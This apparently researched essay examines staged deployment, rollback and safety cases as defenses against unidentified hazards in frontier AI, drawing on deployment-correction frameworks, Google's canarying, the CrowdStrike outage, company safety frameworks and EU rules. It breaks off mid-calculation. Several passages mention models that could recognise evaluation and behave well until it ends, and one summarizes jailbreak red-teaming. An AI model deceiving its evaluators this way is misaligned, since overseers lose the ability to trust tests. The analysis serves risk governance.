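# Staged deployment and model rollback as defenses against unidentified hazards in frontier AI

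## The argument and the conditions it needs

Staged deployment means releasing a system to growing numbers of users or uses, and deciding before each expansion whether to proceed. Rollback means replacing a released version with an earlier one. Software companies use both to limit the damage from faulty updates. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, also use them to argue that a release can be safe enough even if nobody has found every way the model might cause harm. Their reasons are that access grows gradually, the riskiest functions go only to selected users, and the developer can patch or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

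The argument is appealing because developers cannot find every hazard before releasing a model that people can put to almost any use, and staged deployment and rollback offer a way to release it anyway. But these defenses are meant to protect against dangers that no one can yet describe, and they can do so only under certain conditions.

### Safety cases and the search for hazards

The argument fits most naturally in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term as other industries do, to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once assured safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems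 as a whole, and safety cases developed as the alternative. Before a major decision such as whether to deploy, the developer writes a safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides.

A safety case has objectives, a scope, arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an imaginary frontier model. The objective is that the model's yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The scope is a model that anyone can use with a free online account, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to do such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes test results, reports from outside testers and a report on how the developer identified the risks. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only to illustrate the form and do not claim that a case like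 it would suffice. The burden of proof is the same in any real case, where the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the arguments persuade them otherwise.

Showing that a model cannot do A, B or C establishes safety only if there are no other ways it could do serious harm. Developers try to list all the ways, a process called hazard identification, by consulting experts, building taxonomies of risk, and hiring red teams to make the model misbehave. An unidentified hazard is a way of causing harm that the developer's analysis and tests have not found by the time of the decision, so the developer has not tested for it or built a safeguard against it.

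For a railway signal, an engineer can go through the possible states one by one. Nobody can do the same for a system that accepts any text and that strangers will connect to tools its developer has never seen. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave four reasons why assessment before release is unlikely to find every catastrophic risk:

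- The assessment tools are immature, and the space of applications is too broad to cover.
- Some risks exist only outside the laboratory, such as bad interactions with other systems or forms of misuse that the testers did not expect.
- A deceptive model might recognize that it is under evaluation and behave well until the evaluation ends.
- Some harms take time to develop.

A separate difficulty is that users and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, by giving it tools or wrapping it in software that lets it act on its own. Some hazards therefore do not yet exist at the time of the release decision, and no search at that point could find them.

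A developer also can't prove the list of hazards complete by searching further and finding nothing, because a poor team that missed many hazards would report the same result as a thorough team that had none left to find. *Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 page from the UK AI Security Institute, says that a red team's failure to break a safeguard is evidence only if there are separate reasons to think the team capable and well motivated. It also acknowledges that nobody could yet write a full safety case for risks such as loss of control over models much more advanced than those of the time. Buhl and colleagues note that some critics go further and argue that safety cases give false assurance, since an adequate one is very hard to write and review.

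### The argument in its strongest form

Even if everyone admits that the list of hazards is incomplete, a defender of the release can argue that staging it limits the harm from any hazard the search missed, without knowing what that hazard is. When the release begins, only a few people can trigger the hazard or suffer from it. If it is real, it will cause some trouble among them, and the developer will notice, stop the model, and hold back the expansion. On this argument, the total harm is whatever a small group suffered over a short time, a loss that society already accepts from many other products.

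Staged deployment with rollback is a generic defense, a measure claimed to limit harm without knowing in advance what the hazard is. It replaces an open-ended search for hazards with the problem of containing them, which engineers understand much better. It works for a large class of faults and covers many hazards at once, whereas an ordinary safeguard covers the one its designer had in mind.

It works if five things hold:

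1. Small exposure: few people and systems can come to harm through the model during the first stage.
2. Early appearance: the hazard shows itself during that small stage, and does not wait for a larger one.
3. Detection: the developer recognizes the harm before the next expansion.
4. Control: the developer can change or shut off every copy of the model.
5. Tolerable loss: the harm done by the time of the stop, including whatever nobody can undo, is small enough to accept.

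A developer can arrange the first condition alone, by deciding who gets access. Whether a hazard appears early depends largely on the hazard itself, and in particular on which of the reasons given by O'Brien and colleagues explains why testing failed to reveal it. If testers missed something because the range of uses was too wide, a small release helps, since a million people will try things that a red team of fifty never thought of. If the harm takes a year to develop, it won't appear in a stage of a few weeks, just as it didn't appear in testing. A model that could behave well under evaluation could presumably keep doing so through a pilot.

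Misuse is a mixed case. If the first users are a vetted group (an access tier, which gets a defined set of the model's functions), the vetting keeps out the people most likely to misuse the model. A month without incidents among trusted customers is then weak evidence about what everyone else would do.

A developer's control over a model depends on how it releases the model. O'Brien and colleagues confined their proposals to models that the developer or another upstream party serves through an interface. Because these models run on computers that the developer or its partners control, the developer can block particular users, cap each user's hourly output, filter outputs, disable features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. Once the model's parameters are public, these restrictions are largely unenforceable.

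Their report includes an invented scenario in which some of the conditions hold and others fail. After a long period of safe commercial use, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send each hour. The higher limit suddenly makes autonomous agents practical, and startups sell them widely. Investigative journalists then discover that opposition forces have used such agents to destabilize a small country's government. The company learns of this from the press and restores the old limit, with exceptions for safety-critical customers it had approved in advance. The control condition is met throughout, but the early appearance condition is not, because the years of safe use came before the limit was raised. People outside the company detect the harm, and only after it has happened.

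A company with full control of its model must still decide to restrict it. O'Brien and colleagues expected reputational, financial and legal consequences to discourage companies from restricting a model that customers had come to depend on, and they expected competition to discourage them further. Such hesitation delays the response just as a technical obstacle would.

Bounding an unidentified hazard is different from treating it as absent. A developer who bounds the hazard accepts that testing may have missed something, and states how many people it could reach, and for how many days, before the developer stops it. That is a claim about the release, which outsiders can check. A developer who treats the hazard as absent counts the remaining risk as zero because tests found nothing and the first stage passed without apparent problems. The two developers may run identical releases, but at the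 next decision the second sees no reason to keep the stages long, the monitoring tight or the rollback ready.

### How much harm staging prevents

A simple model makes the conditions concrete. Call the time from the first harm until the developer recognizes it the detection delay, and the time from recognition until the behavior has stopped for all affected users the response time. Then:

harm = (harm per user-day) × (users exposed, summed over every day of the detection delay and the response time) + residual harm

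A user-day is one user with access for one day. Residual harm is harm that continues, or that nobody can undo, after the AI model has stopped running. The simplified model of harm used here treats all users as alike and harm as steady. Real hazards rarely fit those assumptions, but the simplified model is good enough to show what staging does.

In an invented example, a developer gives a model to 1 million users for 7 days and then to 100 million. The alternative is to give it to all 100 million on the first day. In both cases an unidentified hazard starts doing harm immediately, and the developer needs one day to respond after recognizing it.

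| Detection delay and response time | Everyone at once | Staged | Exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days + 1 day | 400 million user-days | 4 million user-days | 99% |
| 30 days + 1 day | 3,100 million user-days | 2,407 million user-days | 22% |

In the first row, the developer recognizes the problem on the third day of the small stage, cancels the expansion, and stops the model a day later. The hazard reaches 1 million users for 4 days. In the second row, the small stage ends on schedule before anyone has recognized the problem. The hazard reaches 1 million users for 7 days (7 million user-days) and then 100 million users for the other 24 days (2,400 million user-days). The stages and the developer's ability to stop the model are the same in both rows, but in the second most of the benefit of staging is lost.

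If recognition comes during the small stage, staging cuts exposure in proportion to the sizes of the two groups, here a hundred to one, however long the response then takes. If recognition comes later, staging prevents a fixed 693 million user-days of exposure, because 99 million people went without the model for 7 days. If the harm ran for 100 days, that would be about 7 percent of the total.

So a stage must outlast the detection delay. To get back to 99 percent in the second row, the developer would have to hold the first stage for more than 30 days. But nobody knows the detection delay of a hazard that nobody has identified. A developer can base the stage length on past experience, which will protect against hazards about as visible as the past ones.

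The example overstates the benefit of staging by assuming the same detection delay for both releases. A hundredth of the users will produce roughly a hundredth of the complaints, and a rare harm may not occur at all in a small group. The record of driverless cars illustrates this statistical limit.

It also leaves out the size of the harm. The percentages measure exposure, and the harm per user-day is unknown when the hazard is unidentified. If the potential harm is very large, a 99 percent reduction may still leave far too much, and 4 million user-days provide many opportunities if a single user could start an epidemic. To conclude that the remaining harm is tolerable, and not just much smaller, the defender has to assume a limit on the harm one user can do in one day. That is an assumption about the hazard, and it has to come from the kind of analysis that the argument was supposed to make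 unnecessary. This seems to be the weakest part of the generic defense. A safety case that relies on staging still has to describe the model's worst plausible capabilities, even if it need not list every route by which they could do harm.

Finally, the argument measures time from the first harm. If the first visible sign is itself a catastrophe, staging can prevent repetitions but cannot make that first event smaller. Rollback also leaves residual harm, because a user who has obtained dangerous instructions keeps them after the AI model goes offline, whether 1 million or 100 million people had access.

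### Canary releases

The practice comes from software engineering, where it is usually called canarying. According to *canary analysis* (2018), an article in the magazine *acmqueue*, the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed in 1913 that miners take a caged canary underground to detect dangerous gases. The bird is smaller and breathes faster than the miners, so it succumbs first. In software, the canary is the small part of a service that receives a change while the rest, the control, runs the old version. Engineers compare the two and either continue the rollout or reverse it.

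Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large online services, starts from the same premise as the safety argument for AI. Some defects will reach users because test environments differ from the real one and tests do not cover every scenario. In the chapter's example, a new version fails on 20 percent of the requests it receives. Releasing it to everyone would make a fifth of all requests fail, while a canary release to 5 percent of traffic would make only 1 percent fail. The damage is proportional to the traffic exposed, as in the harm model above, with requests in place of user-days. Google also assumes, for simplicity, that detection and rollback take equally long with and without the canary.

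Much of the chapter covers ways this can go wrong, and several apply directly to AI models. Keeping a canary small protects users but makes its faults harder to detect. A monitor that watches the whole service registers an error rate of 1 percent, which may look like ordinary noise, and the fault becomes clear only when engineers separate the canary's figures from the control's. A canary can also be too short. Where jobs run for hours, it has to last at least as long as one whole job, or it will end before the job can fail. But engineers who release a new version every day cannot let a canary run for a week, so the pace of releases limits how long the stage can last. Google acknowledges that these requirements can conflict.

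The choice of measurements matters even more. Google advises engineers to pick a few, perhaps a dozen at most, that track real problems for users, such as failed requests and slow responses. Staged release therefore relies on more knowledge of the hazard than it first appears to. Engineers need not know which defect is present, but they have already decided which signs would reveal one. This is reasonable for web services, where most faults end in errors or delays. But an AI model that gives a competent answer to someone planning a crime produces neither, and the user is satisfied.

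A footnote in the chapter also limits the calculation to the availability of the service, excluding incidents such as a data leak. Canarying as Google describes it is a method for faults that a rollback can end. Rolling back a release does not undo a leak, so anyone applying the method to AI has to ask how many of a model's possible harms a rollback would end.

### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

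A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 showed what can happen when a release is not staged. CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose Falcon product installs a small program, the sensor, on each customer's computers. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update to Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Members of Congress later used the same figure for the number of devices that crashed.

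CrowdStrike used staged release for only part of its product. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2024 that the company rolled out new sensor code in phases. It ran the code on its own machines first, and customers could then choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update, however, was a file of configuration data that specified which new threats the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 such updates a day, did not treat them as code, and distributed each one to all customers in one session. Any Windows machine that had a recent version of the sensor and was online during the 78 minutes the file was available could receive it.

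CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. In February 2024 the company had added a feature to the sensor whose definition listed 21 input fields, while the code that fed it supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no trouble at first because the tests and early updates all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never read that input. One of the updates of 19 July required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st entry that did not exist, ran past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A checking program had approved the update because it, too, was written for 21 inputs. Meyers testified that the checking program had been in place for over a decade, and his written statement, *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), called this a scenario "which had not occurred before".

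Staged deployment would very likely have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's update of 19 July, because the crashes came almost immediately and were impossible to miss. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one percent of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Because those first machines would still have crashed, gradual delivery would have limited the outage but not prevented it, contrary to what Mark Green, the chairman of the full committee, thought.

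But the underlying defect had already been through a staged release. It was in the sensor code, which CrowdStrike released in its usual phases and made generally available on 28 February, and it remained on customers' machines for nearly five months. The company released four updates for the new feature in March and April, and all four behaved as expected in live use. Running the code on more machines during that time would not have exposed the defect, because no update used the 21st field. The defect therefore did not appear early, even though the code's release was staged. CrowdStrike then listed the earlier successes among its reasons for sending out the updates of 19 July. Because previous releases had gone well, it treated a hazard as absent and had nothing in place to limit the damage.

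The revert protected machines that came online after 05:27, but machines that were already crashing could not stay connected long enough to download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers steps for repairing those machines themselves. Somebody had to restart each computer, delete the faulty file and restart it again, and a congressman from Mississippi pointed out that rural offices could wait days for someone who could do this. CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July. By 29 July about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online, which CrowdStrike counts as close to normal because the number varies by about one percent from week to week. If the response time runs until the behavior has stopped for all affected users, it was closer to ten days than 78 minutes.

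CrowdStrike has since changed its procedure. Configuration updates now go first to the company's own machines, then to customers who volunteer as early adopters, then to everyone else. After each step, engineers study the data coming back during a period of "bake-in time". Customers can also choose to wait longer, but Meyers told the subcommittee that a machine without the latest update lacks the latest information about attackers. An AI developer faces the same conflict when it patches a dangerous loophole. The patch is itself a new release and may be faulty, but releasing it in stages leaves the loophole open for longer.

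A served AI model is easier to roll back than CrowdStrike's update was. The model runs in the developer's or a partner's data centers, so the next request can go to the old version without anyone having to repair millions of computers that belong to other people. But a rollback changes only future outputs and can't undo harm that has already happened. In the CrowdStrike outage on 19 July, hospitals cancelled procedures, airlines grounded flights and some emergency call centers stopped working, and the repairs came too late for people who needed those services that morning.

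## How safety cases, company policies and EU rules use the argument

Software engineers stage a release to catch faults in that release. OpenAI, which calls the practice iterative deployment, claims that it also learns from each release how to make the next model safe. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) traces this view to a change in the company's expectations. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks), to arrive in a sudden jump. It therefore thought it prudent to treat existing systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant, and at first withheld its early language model GPT-2 for this reason. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, in which experience with one carries over to the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

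OpenAI names two safety benefits. The company learns from real use how a model fails and how people misuse it, and society gets time to adapt. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed failures that its pre-release evaluations missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. But the use was internal, so it supports a small first stage and provides little support for releasing a model to the public in order to learn.

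Adaptation may reduce the harm each exposure to a hazard does, but it doesn't reduce the number of people exposed. For instance, people who have heard clumsy voice imitations may be slower to trust a convincing one. This works only if a weak form of the capability comes first and stays around long enough for people to notice it.

The doctrine therefore depends on gradual progress, which it also implicitly relies on to meet the tolerable-loss condition. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the worst it can do should be only slightly worse than what society has already survived. This inference is shaky because a small gain in ability can produce a large increase in harm. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may be only a nuisance, while a slightly better successor completes the attack.

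OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and it expects that the risks of some future model may outweigh the benefits. In that case, it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the AI has developed. In an earlier post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI likewise promised to change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

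Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the 2025 statement. He argued that it tips OpenAI toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would reverse the burden of proof in a safety case. The statement does not go that far, since it retains testing before release and recommends acting before risks fully materialize. But when a company regards release as its main source of safety knowledge, holding a model back seems to reduce safety as well as revenue, so Brundage was right that this view favors release.

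### Deployment corrections

Learning from use protects people only if the developer can act on what it learns. *Deployment corrections*, the 2023 report by O'Brien and colleagues, was an early attempt to describe in full how a developer could do so. It sorts restrictions into five kinds, which differ in how much a developer must know before using them.

| Restriction | Examples | What the developer must know first |
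|---|---|---|
| On users | Blocking a person or group; keeping access only for approved customers | Who is dangerous, or who is safe |
| On frequency | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on users, or on applications built on the model | Only that less use means less harm |
| On capabilities or features | Filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can process at once, limiting fine-tuning (further training by customers) | Which ability does the harm |
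| On uses | Banning high-stakes applications; cutting off web browsing and other tools | In which setting the harm arises |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model, cutting power, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent review | Only that something is seriously wrong |

Frequency limits and shutdown are the generic defenses here. The other three are more precise and disrupt customers less, but the developer can use them well only after it has understood the problem. So a developer facing an unidentified hazard tends to fall back on the broadest measures when it has the least evidence to justify them.

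O'Brien and colleagues propose a four-part process adapted from incident response in cybersecurity. During preparation, the developer traces possible catastrophes to specific weaknesses, sets thresholds that trigger a restriction, decides who has the authority to act, and arranges fallbacks for customers. Monitoring combines records of the model's use with outside sources such as news reports. Execution involves deciding on a restriction, imposing it, and warning regulators and customers. During recovery, the developer repairs and retests the model, restores service, and reviews what went wrong. A security operations center, a team that typically watches for trouble around the clock, could run most of this process.

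Some restrictions should trigger automatically, because a failure may spread faster than people can meet to discuss it. But an automatic trigger needs a warning sign that someone chose in advance, so O'Brien and colleagues keep manual triggers for problems that the monitoring and thresholds miss. A manual trigger is slower, but it is often the only option for an unidentified hazard.

Withdrawing a model can itself do harm, particularly once other businesses depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues note that once a model is built into many other products, shutting it down could lead to deaths in some industries. Any estimate of tolerable loss should include these harms, because a rollback that is too damaging to use provides no protection,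 even if engineers could carry it out quickly.

Their framework does not cover open-weight models, but one of their invented scenarios shows how such a model can change the conditions under which a developer judged its own model safe, even when the developer has complete control of that model. In the scenario, a company has served a powerful model behind filters for six months without misuse. Then the parameters of a rival's model leak, and people use the leaked model to devise attacks on the filters faster than the company can patch them. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but decides that the leaked model could help attackers break into their accounts, so it withdraws its model from everyone.

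### A safety case with a deadline in it

O'Brien and colleagues described how a developer could respond, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) made the speed of that response a numbered premise. Its hypothetical developer serves an AI assistant that, without safeguards, would give real help to someone attempting large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model is incapable of this, so it has to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

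The argument has three main claims. First, the assistant could raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along a particular pathway, such as writing a computer virus. Second, this risk stays below the threshold as long as the developer maintains the safeguards and follows its procedures. Third, the safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

The developer uses familiar safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, and bans repeat offenders. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards, and uses them to update its defenses every 24 hours.

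To measure how well the safeguards work, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests representing what a novice would need to ask. A red team of contractors and bounty hunters then tries to get the answers. The developer pays red-teamers for success and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating time spent evading safeguards to requests fulfilled.

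Constant bans would disrupt this exercise, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the test period.

The next step converts time into risk. For any version of the assistant, or for a world without it,

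expected yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* the harm from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long people persist before they stop, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who has invested time *t*. The integral averages that chance over all attempts. Safeguards enter by delaying progress:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

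The labels *pre* and *post* mean before and after the developer adds safeguards. A novice with the unprotected model fulfills *Q* requests per day, so *r* requests take *r/Q* days. The red team's curves give *E(r)*, the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests. In the equation, a novice facing safeguards reaches the same chance of success, only later. Safeguards prevent harm in this model because some people give up before they reach that point.

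To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and one in ten of those who persist long enough to get all the help they need succeeds.

| | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.10 |

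The assistant's contribution is the difference from the first row, which is 0.98 successes per year without safeguards and 0.08 with them. The developer can multiply this by the harm per success and compare the result with its threshold. The safeguards in this example can still be evaded, but they add 60 days, which is longer than most people are willing to spend.

Since users may later find jailbreaks that the red team missed, Clymer and colleagues have the developer follow three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working during deployment, with permission to search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within one month, restricting access if necessary.

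A simulation of the worst case tests whether one month is short enough to correct a deployment. In it, a universal jailbreak, one that works on any question, suddenly appears and defeats the safeguards. Risk starts to climb at once, but novices still need time to carry out their attempts, so with the example's parameters it takes three months to cross the threshold. A developer that needs one month to correct the deployment therefore has about two months to notice the jailbreak.

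This improves on waiting for harm. The developer watches for a weakening of its safeguards, which comes before the first successful attack, so detection can start early. In the simple harm model above, recognition may come before any harm occurs.

But the calculation depends on knowing the threat. Without a named pathway, experts cannot write representative requests or estimate how many people will try, how quickly help from the model will lead to success, or how much damage a success would do. A few inputs are less specific to the threat, such as the time someone needs to replace a banned account or the time the company needs to cut access, but these describe the developer's defenses and don't give an estimate of harm on their own. The three-month lag also depends on the threat. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and concede that it would be too slow if a jailbreak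 let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open question.

The safety case deals well with unknown holes in the defenses against a known harm. An unidentified hazard is an unknown harm, and the case addresses it only in its first claim, that no other pathway could take the risk above the threshold. That claim rests on one item of evidence, the experts' assessment of tests for dangerous capabilities, while the second claim is supported by layers of further claims and measurements. If the experts overlooked a pathway, the red team is attacking the wrong requests, the risk estimate stays low, and the one-month deadline never starts.

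Another premise is that the model will behave in deployment as it did in evaluation. The example supports this partly with the judgment that language models did not appear able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgment applied to the models of May 2025, and a developer would have to defend it again for each new model.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more useful than having no model. That seems right for comparing safeguards or finding which delay matters most. The model is a weaker basis for claiming that risk is below a particular number, especially when modest changes in how long people persist would change the estimate severalfold.

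### An objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that much of this work starts too late, and that AI researchers borrowed the safety case from older industries but left out much of what made it useful. In those industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The AI research the paper criticizes, including work by Buhl and colleagues and an earlier framework by Clymer and others, concentrates on the decision to release a finished model.

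They compare this with aviation. Manufacturers test engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. A lack of crashes in testing would be a poor substitute for those decisions. In their view, an AI safety case that rests mainly on the developer's failure to find a problem at the end of development omits most of the evidence that would persuade a safety engineer. Such a case may become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

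Feakins and colleagues recommend that a developer first try to remove a hazard and then reduce its likelihood or severity. Staging can reduce severity by limiting who can use the model. British regulation also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the developer should keep reducing it until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the gain. Under that test, a developer couldn't defend a dangerous release by pointing to its small first stage if a reasonable change in training would have removed the danger. O'Brien and colleagues also give priority to designing hazards out, and present corrections after release as a backup.

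The best reply is that the misuse case continues after release. Clymer and colleagues call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and they apply this through continuing red-teaming and a one-month deadline. A defender can add that an aircraft designer understands how a wing will fail, while nobody can yet predict a large neural network's behavior from its design. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, could work for such systems. If a model's design provides weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft's does, more of the evidence has to come from tests and observed use.

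That reply addresses the complaint about what happens after release, but not the one about development. The misuse example starts with a model that already has dangerous abilities and doesn't address whether the developer could have trained it without them. An appendix discusses removing hazardous training data and making a model unlearn dangerous skills, but the case requires neither. If developers understand their designs too poorly to show from them that a model is safe, a regulator could treat that as a reason to limit release more tightly just as well as a reason to rely more on experience.

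The alternative also has a gap, because it provides no way to bound hazards that nobody has listed. Feakins and colleagues work through an argument for two hazards they have already named, deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their method would probably make developers more thorough, so some hazards would surface earlier.

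### What company frameworks promise

Safety cases this detailed exist only as examples so far. Most developers have instead published a frontier safety framework, a company policy on how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risk management, scored 12 of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

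Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, one of the weakest areas. Their frameworks concentrate on categories such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and lack a process for detecting others. Another of the weakest areas was defining how much risk they would accept, where all 12 scored below 25 percent. Many relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

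The two gaps make each other worse. A company that searches little for unknown hazards must rely more on containing them, but an outsider can judge whether containment is good enough only if the company has stated how much loss it would tolerate.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards later, without specifying them. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. This is a practical weakness in a defense that depends on stopping quickly, because the harm may continue while the company settles who can order the stop.

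The scores measure written commitments, which may understate or overstate what companies do. A company with a vague framework might respond well in an emergency, but outsiders could not have relied on that before the release. The scores also involve judgment, though the researchers published their reasoning for all 780. The wording of frameworks also has growing legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

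### Staged access in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union has written staged access into official guidance. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, released in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, and companies may use other methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

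Measure 5.1 of the Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to appropriate safety mitigations and gives eight examples. The fourth is "staging the access to the model". The Code suggests three ways to do this, which a company can combine: opening the API (the interface through which other software uses a model) only to vetted users, admitting more users step by step in light of what monitoring after release shows, and "initially" withholding the model's parameters from public download.

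So staging is optional, and the measure sets no minimum length for a stage, no maximum number of users, and no result that a company must see before expanding access. A company that relies on staging must still send the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report describing each mitigation, how it meets the standard in Measure 5.1, and its limitations. That standard includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which a pilot with friendly customers would do little to establish.

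The last of the three options fits poorly with the others. A company can reverse an expansion of API access the next day, but publishing a model's parameters is irreversible. Delaying publication gives the company time to find problems beforehand, but the word "initially" implies that it will eventually publish them.

Other parts of the Code fill some gaps in the company frameworks. Signatories commit to open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. When they decide whether risks are acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for incomplete tests, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people circumventing safeguards. After release, they monitor the model, for example through user reports, bug bounties and searches of public forums, and they give independent evaluators access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also state in advance which foreseeable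 conditions would undermine their justification for release. This last duty may be the most useful for a staged release, because companies must name the findings that would make them stop.

The Code handles unidentified hazards mostly through that margin. Signatories judge whether each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and they set measurable tiers or other criteria for each identified risk. They can't set a tier for a risk that nobody has identified. A cautious company could widen its margin to cover such risks, but the Code gives no method for deciding by how much.

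### The Commission's power to order a stop

A developer may also find a problem and decline to act on it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *Article 93* of the Act lets it make requests of a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to take steps to comply with its legal duties, or to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the Union, the Commission can also ask for measures to reduce risk.

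Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Providers that don't comply with a request can be fined. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

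These powers close a gap in the voluntary arrangements, under which a company could be technically able to stop a model but have good commercial reasons not to. They are less suited to emergencies. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it prefers to start with less formal compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases in which those are not enough. If officials must notice a hazard, discuss it with the company and perhaps evaluate the model before they make a request, the response will probably take weeks.

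Understaffing may slow the EU AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare notes that this does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

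The Commission's intervention is thus most useful when a harm persists or a company refuses to act on a known harm. If a harm spreads within days, people still depend on the developer to notice it and stop the model.

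## Driverless cars and what an uneventful stage can prove

Before each expansion, a developer has to judge whether the system is safe enough for more people. Engineers who study driverless cars have calculated how much a stage without accidents proves, and the evidence is weak whenever the next stage is much larger. Driverless-car companies still rely on such evidence when they open their services one city at a time. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the public could ride in Waymo's robotaxis, which are taxis without a human driver, in 10 U.S. cities.

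### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a fixed chance *p* of doing harm each time someone uses it, and the outcome of one use doesn't affect the next. The chance that *n* uses all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a quiet stage leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

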